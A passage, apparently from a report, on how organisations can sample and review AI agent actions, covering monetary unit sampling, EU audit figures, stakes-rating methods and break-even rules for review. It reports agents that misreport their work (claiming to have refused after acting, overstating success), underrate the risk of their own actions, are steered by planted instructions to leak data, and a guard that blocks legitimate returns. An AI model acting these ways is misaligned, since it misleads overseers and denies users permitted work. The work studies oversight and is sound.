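Accepting a small risk of being wrong greatly reduces the number of payments an auditor has to check. An auditor who wanted complete certainty would do best to check the payments from the largest down, until the unchecked ones totaled less than the tolerable amount. In the example, this would take 5,590 checks, compared with 82 for 95% confidence.

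The ideal plan would draw each transaction with a probability proportional to its dollar error. Dividing the error in any drawn transaction by its probability would then give the total error, so the auditor would need to check only one. This requires knowing the errors beforehand, but the auditor can use AI predictions instead, multiplying each recorded value by its predicted taint (the share of the value that is wrong) and drawing in proportion to the result. A $2,000 payment with a predicted taint of 50% would be ten times as likely to be drawn as another $2,000 payment with a predicted taint of 5%.

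Shekhar and colleagues use predictions to set the selection probabilities in this way only if the auditor knows how far off the predictions can be, for example that every one is within 10% of the truth. Without such a range, a badly wrong payment that the AI rated as nearly perfect would have a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight if drawn, and the auditor could not tell how large a bet is safe. The condition is very hard to meet for ordinary accounts. A correct payment has a taint of zero, and only a prediction of exactly zero is within 10% of that, so the AI could not raise a false alarm on even one correct payment.

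When the accuracy of the AI's predictions is unknown, the auditor draws payments by recorded value, as in monetary unit sampling, and uses the predictions afterwards to adjust the estimate. If the drawn payments have higher predicted taints than the draw would produce on average, they probably also contain more real error than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the predictions have matched the auditor's findings so far, and it shrinks toward zero if the two are unrelated. The error guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictions are, and good predictions let the audit stop sooner.

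In simulations with a target interval five percentage points wide, sampling transactions by recorded value required far fewer checks than sampling them with equal probability. With equal probability and no further refinements, the auditor had to check every transaction. Accurate predictions reduced the number of checks further, but poor ones saved little. Every transaction in these simulations was at least slightly misstated, whereas real accounts are mostly correct, so the savings could be quite different in practice. The method also assumes that the error in a transaction cannot exceed its recorded value, so it has the same trouble with understatements.

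### Auditing the EU budget

Public auditors also weight samples by value. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2023/67 lets the national authorities that audit EU-funded programmes select items with either equal probability or probability proportional to size, and it includes formulas for monetary unit sampling.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the whole EU budget every year, treats an error level above 2% of spending as material, meaning large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the audit. Under its *Assurance model*, the Court normally accepts an audit risk of 5%. In 2025, audited spending was €130.8 billion, so the threshold was about €2.6 billion. The Court estimated the error at 3.8%, or about €5 billion, as Apelblat (2026) reports in *The devil in the details*. For the seventh year in a row, the Court issued an "adverse" opinion on spending,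 which means that problems are widespread.

The estimate rests on a random sample of around 800 transactions, a European Commission figure reported in The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit*. That is one checked transaction for about every €160 million of spending. For 2024, the Court estimated an error of 3.6%, with a confidence interval from 2.6% to 4.6%, a range given in The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. The whole interval is above 2%, so the verdict is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. But if the margin for 2025 is similar, the rise from 3.6% to 3.8% is far too small to show that spending got worse.

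The Commission does not trust the Court's extrapolation from the sample and says that most errors are later corrected and the money recovered. The Court regards the Commission's own estimates as minimum figures. Both also have to decide what counts as an error. Apelblat lists ineligible costs, breaches of procurement rules and missing documents among the most common errors, but a payment with a missing document may still have gone to the right recipient. Reviewers of AI outputs would have to make the same decision before they could assign a taint.

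### AI outputs without an invoice

Monetary unit sampling applies almost unchanged to an AI agent that makes payments, grants refunds or approves expense claims. It also works on a continuous stream of payments, because staff can keep a running total and check each payment that contains a selected dollar. If the sample contains no errors, the upper limit on total error is three sampling intervals whether the agent spends $7 million or $70 million, although the number of checks grows with the spending.

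PracTools describes the method in terms of any "measure of size", so the units do not have to be dollars. A hospital could weight an AI system's advice by the number of patients who will receive it, and the upper limit would then be a number of patients.

But an AI output seldom comes with a number like the one on an invoice. A supplier usually has its own record of what a customer owes, so an auditor can compare that record with the customer's and calculate the taint. An overpayment also cannot exceed the payment, and the Stringer bound depends on this 100% limit on the taint. When the stakes of an AI output are only estimated, the actual harm can be many times the estimate.

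Suppose staff apply the $73,500 interval to a mixed stream of AI work, and a change to a server's settings that was rated at $50 causes a $1 million outage. The change had a 1 in 1,470 chance of selection. If staff draw it, its taint (harm divided by recorded value) is 20,000, and the projected misstatement is $1.47 billion. Far more likely, they miss it, find no errors in the sample, and report 95% confidence that the total harm is no more than $220,500, less than a quarter of the harm from this one change. A sample that gave every item an equal chance would not depend on the rating, but it would probably miss the change too.

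## Estimating the stakes of an AI action before its consequences are known

A sample can favour high-stakes items only if every item is rated for stakes, including those nobody will review, so each rating has to take little time and computation. To stop harmful actions as well as count them, reviewers also need the rating before the action takes effect. Because future harm cannot be measured directly, most methods estimate something that tends to accompany it, such as whether an action can be undone.

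### Fixed ratings by type of action

The simplest method is a table of tools, each with a rating that someone chose in advance. When an agent wants to use a tool, software looks up the rating by the tool's name. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents such a table for 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Its ratings describe *reversibility*, meaning whether someone can undo an action and what undoing it would take.

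| Class | What happens if the action was a mistake | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it, as when private data reaches outsiders | 115 |

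The table also contains rules that lower a rating for specific uses of a tool, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. These rules have to be narrow. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes the data.

Different people can give the same tool different ratings. Developers often attach labels to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the resulting ratings differed from those in their table. If a person had to approve every action rated R2 or higher, relying on the developers' labels would exempt 20 tools that need approval according to the table. Sufi then rated 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions and matched the table on only 75. Most of his other ratings were higher than the table's, partly because the definitions leave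 room for interpretation. For example, an edit may be reversible while the notification it sends to outsiders is not.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved that work, but if both edits were on the same line, the software left the file for a person to sort out.

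A table that rates severity by tool name also gives the same rating to deleting one record and deleting a million. *CASEL* (2026) addresses this by multiplying each tool's fixed severity by a factor for scope, such as the number of records or the amount of money.

### Reversibility, scope and privilege

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades actions by their effects. The grade depends on whether the action can be reversed, whether it reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts (*scope*), and whether it gives someone new access or powers (*privilege*).

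| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a safeguard blocked it |
| L2 | Reversible effect on the current user only |
| L3 | Irreversible effect on the current user only |
| L4 | Effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Someone gained access or other powers |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that become more severe |

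For a completed harmful action, the software checks privilege first, then scope, then reversibility. Suppose an agent deletes one of the user's files from a drive that keeps no old versions. The deletion gives nobody new access and affects only the user, but it is irreversible, so it is L3. If the agent instead shares the file with an outsider, the action is L5 because that person gains access.

Grading by effect can reveal harm that a check on one tool would miss. In a simulated office, attackers planted instructions in the material that an agent read. A defence that removed dangerous tools appeared to cut the attackers' success rate from 40% to zero, because the standard check looked only for an email to the attacker. But in one of 55 runs, the agent sent the attacker's message in a calendar invitation. This run rated L4 on the scale.

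Owiredu-Ashley designed the scale for actions that have already happened. The software could also grade a proposed action, because it takes reversibility and privilege from a table of tools and usually finds the scope in the details of the command. In the tests, though, the software was given the attacker's goal and counted only actions that advanced it. Without that important information, it would grade every email to an outsider L4, because it may be unclear before an ordinary email goes out whether the user wanted it sent.

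Three AI judges read plain descriptions of 188 runs and gave the same level as the software in 86% to 97% of them. All three graded the chains L4 instead of L6, but there were only three chains, and the judges had a reasonable case for L4. In the paper's example, an agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. In the scale's own table, sending is L4 and deleting is L3, so the second step is less severe than the first.

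The levels also don't measure the size of an action's consequences. Sharing a lunch menu is L5, while deleting the only copy of a company's accounts may be L3. Reviewers can use the levels as strata and choose a sampling rate for each, but they cannot use the levels in monetary unit sampling unless someone decides how many times worse an L5 action is than an L3 one.

### Formal descriptions of which actions undo which

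An expert can describe how the actions in a system relate, rather than rate each tool, and software can then work out whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to customer service agents. Given a proposed action, the expert's description and the current state of the database, the software searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one and gives that sequence a score between 0 and 1.

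| Type | Relation | Score | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another action reverses it exactly | *w* | None |
| T2 | The same tool can reverse it while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| T3 | Another action partly makes up for it, at a known kind of cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
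| T4 | It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| T5 | Its effect leaves the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

The weight *w* is the expert's confidence in the entry, and the loss is the share of value that recovery would not restore. If *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 10%, the score is 0.855.

A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. Suppose an agent changes a customer's baggage, which scores 0.99, and then the flight, which scores 0.855. The sequence scores 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the agent may proceed. If it also emails a certificate, the score falls to zero and POLAR blocks the sequence. This rule catches one irreversible step among many safe ones, but it does not add up small losses, so a sequence of 20 steps that each score 0.81 would also pass.

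Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models in simulated airline, retail and telephone customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, four of them for the airline. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, although customers may legitimately ask for these and an exchange can have low stakes even if it is irreversible.

The airline gains may come just from refusing more often. The airline has no exact reversals, so when the researchers let POLAR use only those, it blocked nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. The method also depends on the expert describing each action completely. If the expert forgets to record that an action sends an email, POLAR may approve the action because it can reverse the database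 entry.

### Probes of a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's situation or its next step. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe requires very little extra computation.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes at the bank Barclays to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk before the agent writes it. The probes first convert the activations into features that people can inspect, many of which relate to passwords and accounts. The researchers tested the probes on calls kept out of the training data.

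| Model | High-risk calls | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69 | 49 | 3 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89 | 61 | 7 | 21 |

The probes rated 90.3% of all calls correctly for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. Rating every call as low risk would have been correct almost as often, 88.8% and 86.7% of the time. The probes are more useful for choosing which calls to review. The GPT-OSS probe rated 69 of 987 calls as high risk, and 49 of them were. A random sample of 69 would have included about five high-risk calls. But reviewers who checked only the calls the probe rated as high risk would have missed 20 of the 69 calls that were actually high risk.

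A simpler probe that directly used the activations recognised 64 of 83 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and rated 11 as low-risk. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of their main method because it lets an auditor see which features led to a warning.

Both probes learned from risk ratings that the researchers assigned by looking for keywords in tool names, not from actual harm. Sending an email or running a command is therefore always rated high risk, and a search is always rated low risk. Once the agent has named a tool, a lookup table could assign the same rating without error, so a probe offers an earlier warning but not a better estimate of the stakes.

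McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to predict from a whole conversation whether an AI's response could have serious consequences. The probes use about a million times less compute than comparable language-model monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If a probe performed this well on the 10,000 payments, staff would check about 120 to find 21 or 22 of the 50 large ones. Real cases may be harder to classify, because the researchers removed conversations whose stakes were ambiguous. They suggest using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

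### Dry runs and simulated outcomes

Some tools have a preview mode that reports what a command would change without making the change. An agent about to delete old files can first list them, and a list of 40,000 files is a clear warning. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in two tests that a file-editing preview left the files untouched. However, many tools have no preview, and a preview shows only the immediate change, such as which files would be deleted, and not who needs them.

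A simulation can look further ahead by predicting what would happen after a proposed action, given a description of the current situation. *False Prophets* (2026) describes language models that predict the output of a command, so an agent can try the command without a real computer. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the software simulates each possible action several steps ahead and discards any that leads to an unsafe state. If no actions remain, the agent does not act.

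Looking only a few steps ahead takes little computation but misses later harm, while exploring many possible futures quickly becomes computationally demanding, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes. The agent may also use the simulator poorly, the main finding of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). A simulator can predict only the effects that its model or its designers account for. If it omits a hospital's dependence on a server, shutting down the server will look harmless in every run.

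### Why early estimates go wrong

The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In one version the computer is running video-editing software, and in the other it is running a monitor in an intensive care unit. The command itself contains little of the information needed to estimate the stakes. According to the paper, they depend on factors including how harmful the direct effect is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, what else depends on them, whether anyone can intervene, and whether the effect is reversible.

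Whether an action can be reversed may depend on small details. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it, text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

An action can also lead to harm many steps later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from an early irreversible action includes everything it sets in motion. Reading a confidential file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can leak the file through the web address it requests. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, therefore, once an agent has read data, any action that could send data to an unapproved destination becomes R4. They applied the rule to recordings of agents under attack and could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.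 The rule would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that covered only actions that change something. It would have added nine approval requests to the 1,895 in 1,209 ordinary runs.

Rare losses make the average loss hard to estimate from experience. Suppose a certain command is harmless 999 times in 1,000 and causes $1 million of damage the other time, so its average cost is $1,000. A company that runs it 200 times has an 82% chance of seeing no damage, and might then estimate the average cost at zero. If the company does see damage, its average loss over those runs will be at least $5,000 per command, five times the true average.

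New kinds of action have no history from which to estimate their stakes. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, needs data on past outages to predict which code changes will cause new ones. When Tatsat and Shater applied their probes to an unfamiliar set of tools, the predicted risk level matched the reference level only 44% to 53% of the time, partly because the researchers had to guess how the new tools fit into the old risk levels. Waghmare and Sufi avoid guessing by giving every unknown tool the highest rating, but a company that often adds tools would then send many harmless actions to review.

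### The agent's own account

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as less risky when it appears to be their own. A company that asks an agent how much harm its action could cause may therefore get an underestimate, even though the agent knows what it is trying to do. In the study, models rated the same action either in a new conversation or as something they had just done. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own. Shifts toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer than shifts toward a lower one. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project.

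More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from seeing the action among its own earlier messages. Showing the action to the model in a new conversation is therefore an easy partial remedy.

A model may also recognise a danger in general but overlook it while working. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models released mostly in 2024. The models recognised more than 98% of risky actions described in general terms and an average of 78% of those in detailed records of an agent's work. When they had to act in the same situations themselves, they behaved safely only 13% of the time.

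Agents' reports on their own results can be equally unreliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model predicted that it had succeeded on 77% of its tasks, but the true figure was 22%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Newer models may be better at judging the stakes of their own actions, but better judgement of risk would not help when a model misunderstands what it is acting on. An agent that shuts down an intensive care monitor because it thinks the monitor is an editing computer will also report that the stakes are low, so the misunderstanding that caused the error also hides it from review.

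### What a wrong rating does to the sample

If the records show a $100,000 payment as $50, its chance of selection under monetary unit sampling falls from 100% to less than 0.1%, as with the underpaid invoice in the previous section.

| Sampling plan | Chance of selection if recorded as $100,000 | If recorded as $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary unit sampling with a $73,500 interval | 100% | 0.07% |
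| All 50 large payments, 121 middle and 29 small | 100% | 0.32% |
| 200 payments at random | 2% | 2% |

A plain random sample is about 30 times as likely as monetary unit sampling to select this payment. The opposite mistake, such as recording a $50 payment as $100,000, does much less harm because it wastes only one check. But if 1% of the 9,000 small payments had this error, staff would use 90 of their 200 checks on them.

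Ratings can produce a good sample even if their dollar values are wrong, because choosing what to review depends more on whether the ratings are right relative to one another. If every rating is ten times too low, the most serious items are still the most likely to enter a sample of the same size. However, any bound on total harm that staff calculate from the sample will also be ten times too low.

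Suppose the payments had no recorded amounts, and a probe sorted them into small, middle and large with the same error rates as the GPT-OSS probe. It would rate about 36 of the 50 large payments as large and 12 as small. It would also rate about 185 small payments and 45 middle ones as large. Staff would then have about 266 payments rated large but could check only 200. If they chose those 200 at random, they would review about 27 of the truly large payments, for a value coverage of 37%. With the correct amounts, they could reach 72%. A random sample of 200 from all the payments averages only 2%, so even a rating with this many errors is far better than random sampling.

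Staff can guard against wrong ratings with a *floor rate*, a minimum random sampling rate that applies even to items rated as low-stakes. A floor of 1% on the payments rated small would use about 90 of the 200 checks. It would raise the chance of catching a single large payment recorded as $50 only from 0.07% to 1%. The floor is more useful for discovering that the ratings are unreliable. If 12 large payments a week were rated small, staff would find at least one about every nine weeks.

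## When a review is worth its cost

A sampling plan divides up a given number of checks, but it does not determine whether a particular check is worth making or whether staff should make more or fewer checks. Decision theory addresses both questions by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The expected value of information

The *expected value of information* is the average gain from learning something before making a decision. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, credits this way of valuing information to R. A. Howard (1966) and others. Raiffa and Schlaifer applied the same kind of reasoning to the economics of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which Wiley reissued in 2000.

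If a $2,000 payment from the AI agent has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong, staff who let it through without review lose $40 on average. A perfect reviewer would prevent that loss, so perfect information about the payment is worth $40, the most any review of it can save on average. A reviewer who catches and fixes 80% of errors saves $32 on average.

Information has this kind of value only if it can change what someone does. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes from Cambridge, gives the basic theorem that it is better to wait for free evidence if it might change a decision. A review that cannot change the decision about an item has no value for that item, however high the stakes. For example, once a bank has settled a $100,000 payment that nobody can recover, a review cannot save any of the money. Jarmak recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change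 the outcome, since a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result.

The same principle can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed for a comparison. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compares two procedures on 48 reports from a study of electricity in Singapore. The procedures agreed on 43 reports, which therefore could not affect the result, so rechecking the other five was enough to prove an exact tie.

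### The break-even rule

A review of a single item pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the item is wrong, *d* is the probability that the reviewer catches and fixes the error, *L* is the stakes and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose that a review costs $20, the error rate is 2% and reviewers fix 80% of errors.

| Payment | Average loss prevented | Net gain from a review |
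|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.80 | −$19.20 |
| $2,000 | $32 | $12 |
| $100,000 | $1,600 | $1,580 |

The break-even payment is $20 / (0.02 × 0.8), or $1,250.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, states an equivalent rule for figures that software reads from invoices and bank statements. A figure should go to review only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

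where *q* is the probability that it is correct and *r* is the probability that it will still be wrong after review. In the payment example, *q* is 0.98. Reviewers miss a fifth of the 2% of payments that are wrong, so *r* is 0.004, and the rule again gives a break-even of $1,250.

Lonkar's version makes it easy to include mistakes that reviewers introduce. *Who Should Verify?* also compares two AI reviewers on a set of answers, 786 of which were correct at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but turned 122 correct answers into errors. That left 762 correct, so its review would not have been worthwhile even if it were free. GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 errors and introduced only 66, which left 813 correct.

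If reviewers wrongly changed 0.5% of the correct payments, and each of these mistakes cost as much as an agent error, the break-even payment size would rise from $1,250 to about $1,800. Above about 1.6%, review would do net harm at any payment size. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that review makes a set of decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on that set. In their test, the AI was right on about 93% of the cases that went to review. A reviewer with 90% accuracy made the results worse, and one with 95% accuracy made them better.

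The stakes can also depend on the kind of mistake the AI might make. The AI in that test predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. Yu and colleagues assigned a penalty of one unit to a review, three to a false alarm, and 100 to a missed warm day. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the river is safe is then worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction that it is too warm is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 33%. An agent that screens invoices could also need two thresholds, because paying a fraudulent invoice may cost far more than delaying an honest one.

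### Choosing with a limited budget

If staff can do only a fixed number of reviews, they should rank the items by expected saving (the loss prevented minus the cost of the review) and work down the list until the budget runs out or the saving reaches zero. Yu and colleagues prove that this minimises the total expected cost, provided that reviewing one item does not change the value of reviewing another. If the limit is time and some reviews take longer than others, staff should rank by expected saving per hour instead.

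With 200 reviews, staff would check all 50 large payments and 150 of the $2,000 ones, for a net saving of $80,800. Another 800 reviews would cover the remaining $2,000 payments and add $9,600 to the net saving. Every review after that loses money, and checking all 10,000 payments would cost $82,400 more than it saved.

Reviewing the 50 large payments provides most of the benefit, $79,000. Reviewing the 950 middle payments as well may not be worthwhile if the extra work causes approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that more requests to review the actions of coding agents improve the outcome up to a point and then make it worse. Suppose that adding the middle payments lowers the share of errors that reviewers fix from 80% to 70%. Each middle review still appears to save $8, but the total saving falls to $76,600, less than the $79,000 from reviewing the large payments alone.

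### Reviews that hold up other work

A review also delays whatever is waiting behind it. If that delay costs $12, each review in the example costs $32 in total, and reviewing the $2,000 payments only breaks even.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts and later has to repair the errors it missed. An hour of review has a congestion cost, which rises as the team gets busier. The team should review a draft only if its probability of error is above

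congestion cost / (review effectiveness × loss from a missed error)

Review effectiveness here is the rate at which time spent on a draft removes its remaining risk.

In an example with illustrative numbers, risky drafts become more common, so the team has more to check. The average wait more than doubles and the congestion cost triples. The chance of error needed to justify a review then rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error is no longer reviewed. A draft with a 50% chance still is, but for about 13 minutes instead of 46.

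Reviewers in this model respond sensibly to a long queue, but they check less when more drafts are wrong. Telling them to be more careful would only lengthen the queue. More reviewers, fewer drafts, or drafts that are easier to check would lower the threshold.

The model also implies that a reviewer should stop checking a draft once its remaining chance of error has fallen to the threshold. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar result and concludes that a more accurate AI saves checking time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work, until the AI is accurate enough to go unchecked. Suppose that an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. A well-informed reviewer would then let errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 2% of them wrong or 30%. This conclusion depends on the assumption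 that each further minute of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers. Each draft contained nine figures from three companies' financial reports, and some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contained an error.

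In 120 reviews, Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate. In 96% of these reviews, the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up none in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even rate, it looked up all nine in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upward it did so in every review.

The reviewer thus came close to the break-even rule for a full check but neglected partial checks. In a separate test, a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer chose to look up the incorrect figure about twice as often as would be expected by chance. At an error rate of 5%, the average time lost would be 30 minutes with no check, 27 with a full check and about 23 with one lookup.

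A false error rate did much more damage. When 30% of drafts contained an error but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

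The experiment tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs, and people might behave differently. But any reviewer who follows the break-even rule needs a realistic estimate of the error rate, and an organisation can usually get one only by reviewing items.

### What one payment reveals about the others

The break-even rule treats each payment as unrelated to the others. This is reasonable if errors are independent and staff already know the error rate. They would then learn nothing from a sample, so they should review every payment of a given size or none. The quality-control statistician W. E. Deming derived such an all-or-nothing rule for factories. Papadakis, who described several manufacturing cases in 1985, notes that the rule assumes a stable process, with continuous monitoring to exclude batches made while something was wrong.

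An AI agent may be much less stable. A model update or a new invoice format can introduce a fault that repeats across thousands of payments. Suppose that in one week out of 100, a fault makes the agent send half of the $50 payments to the wrong accounts. The payments go out together at the end of the week, so staff can stop them if they find the fault before then. The fault would cost $216,000 more than the errors of a normal week. An investigation costs $5,000 and is certain to find the fault. Investigating every week would cost $5,000 a week to avoid an average weekly loss of $2,160.

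Checking one small payment has a 40% chance of finding an error in a week with the fault and a 1.6% chance in a normal week. Finding an error raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 20%, which easily justifies an investigation. After allowing for false alarms, the check gains about $745 on average, although its value under the rule for isolated payments was −$19.20. Ten checks, followed by an investigation if at least two find errors, gain about $1,760. The benefit does not keep growing, because 100 checks would cost $2,000, nearly as much as the fault costs in an average week.

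Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, shows that the best sample size depends strongly on whether a factory's normal error rate varies between batches. If the rate is constant and acceptable, the only reason to sample is to catch an occasional bad batch, and the best sample size grows with the logarithm of the batch size. If the rate varies and some normal batches are also unacceptable, inspectors have to use the sample to sort good batches from bad ones. In one of Hald's models, the best sample size then grows much faster, with the two-thirds power of the batch size.

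One correction can also fix several errors if they share a source. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examines reviews of a database of facts about connected entities, such as people or companies. Reviewing one entity can correct several facts, so staff can remove more than one error per unit of review cost. Similarly, 30 payments of $50 might depend on one supplier's bank details. If those details have a 2% chance of being wrong, checking them prevents an average loss of $24, so a $20 review is worth its cost even though a $20 review of any one payment would not be.

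A company that never reviews small payments cannot learn that its estimate of their error rate is out of date. Theorists call this kind of problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (2023) explains that someone sorting apples learns whether one is rotten only by tasting it. Earlier, Neyman allocation assigned 29 of the 200 checks to small payments. Using those checks on $2,000 payments instead would save about $900 a week by preventing more direct losses. But in the example with the fault, the 29 checks on small payments would be worth roughly $2,000 a week as a warning.

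Staff may also want to know when they can stop reviewing the agent's work. For a $2,000 payment, the break-even error rate is 1.25%. Lijo divides three, the factor for 95% confidence in monetary unit sampling, by the break-even rate to get the number of error-free checks required, which is 240 in this case. Because reviewers here find only 80% of errors, staff would need about 300 reviews in a row without finding one. For the $100,000 payments, they would need about 15,000. At 50 reviews a week, that would take nearly six years, and a new version of the agent could make the earlier evidence obsolete.

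### How much the guesses matter

Lonkar says that organisations must estimate the loss, the review cost and the residual error rate, or set them through a documented policy. The review cost is usually the easiest to estimate, because staff can time a review. The error rate is harder, since a random sample of 200 payments could narrow it only to between about 0.5% and 5%. For most AI outputs, the loss is also a guess.

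The share of errors that reviewers fix is often a guess too, and their confidence is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident even as they missed silent defects. Reviewers can also fail to correct an error that has been flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people successfully correct 80% of those, so only 64% are fixed. At that rate, the break-even in the payment example would be about $1,560.

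| Error rate | Share of errors fixed | Cost of a review | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $20 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 80% | $20 | $500 |
| 0.5% | 80% | $20 | $5,000 |
| 2% | 40% | $20 | $2,500 |
| 2% | 80% | $60 | $3,750 |
| 0.5% | 40% | $60 | $30,000 |

The break-even varies 60-fold across the rows, but only the decision about the $2,000 payments changes. The $100,000 payments are worth reviewing in every row, and the $50 payments in none. A wrong decision close to the break-even also costs little. If the true error rate is 1%, each unnecessary review of a $2,000 payment loses $4.

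Trusting the AI too much usually costs more than trusting it too little, because an unnecessary review wastes at most $20, while skipping a necessary one can cost thousands. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold loses nearly five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold.

The number of checks doesn't have to be exact either. In one of Hald's models, halving or doubling the best sample size raises the avoidable costs by no more than about 14%. He concludes that choosing the right model matters more than knowing its parameters precisely. For an AI agent, staff should therefore first find out whether its errors are independent or tend to come in batches.

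Precise estimates matter most when many items are close to the threshold. Yu and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which river forecasts were wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the forecasting system's own confidence did, but decisions based on it cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416. At the 1% threshold for "safe" forecasts, it had to distinguish between very small probabilities after training on only 1,195 days. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simpler rule.

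## Ranking by uncertainty, by stakes or by both

The break-even rule requires both the probability that an item is wrong and its stakes, but an organisation may have a good estimate of only one. Several studies, most of them simulations, have compared the results of spending a fixed review budget on the items that rank highest on one, the other or both.

### A simulated agent with a fixed budget for checks

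*CASEL* simulates 6,000 runs of an AI agent, each 20 actions long, and repeats the simulation 20 times. In these runs, 58% of the actions only read information, 28% make a reversible change and 14% make an irreversible one. Stakes range from 0 to 1 and are mostly below 0.2 for reading and above 0.55 for irreversible actions. The ranking rules use imperfect estimates of each action's stakes and chance of failure, and allow four possible responses.

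| Response | Available for | Failures that remain | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
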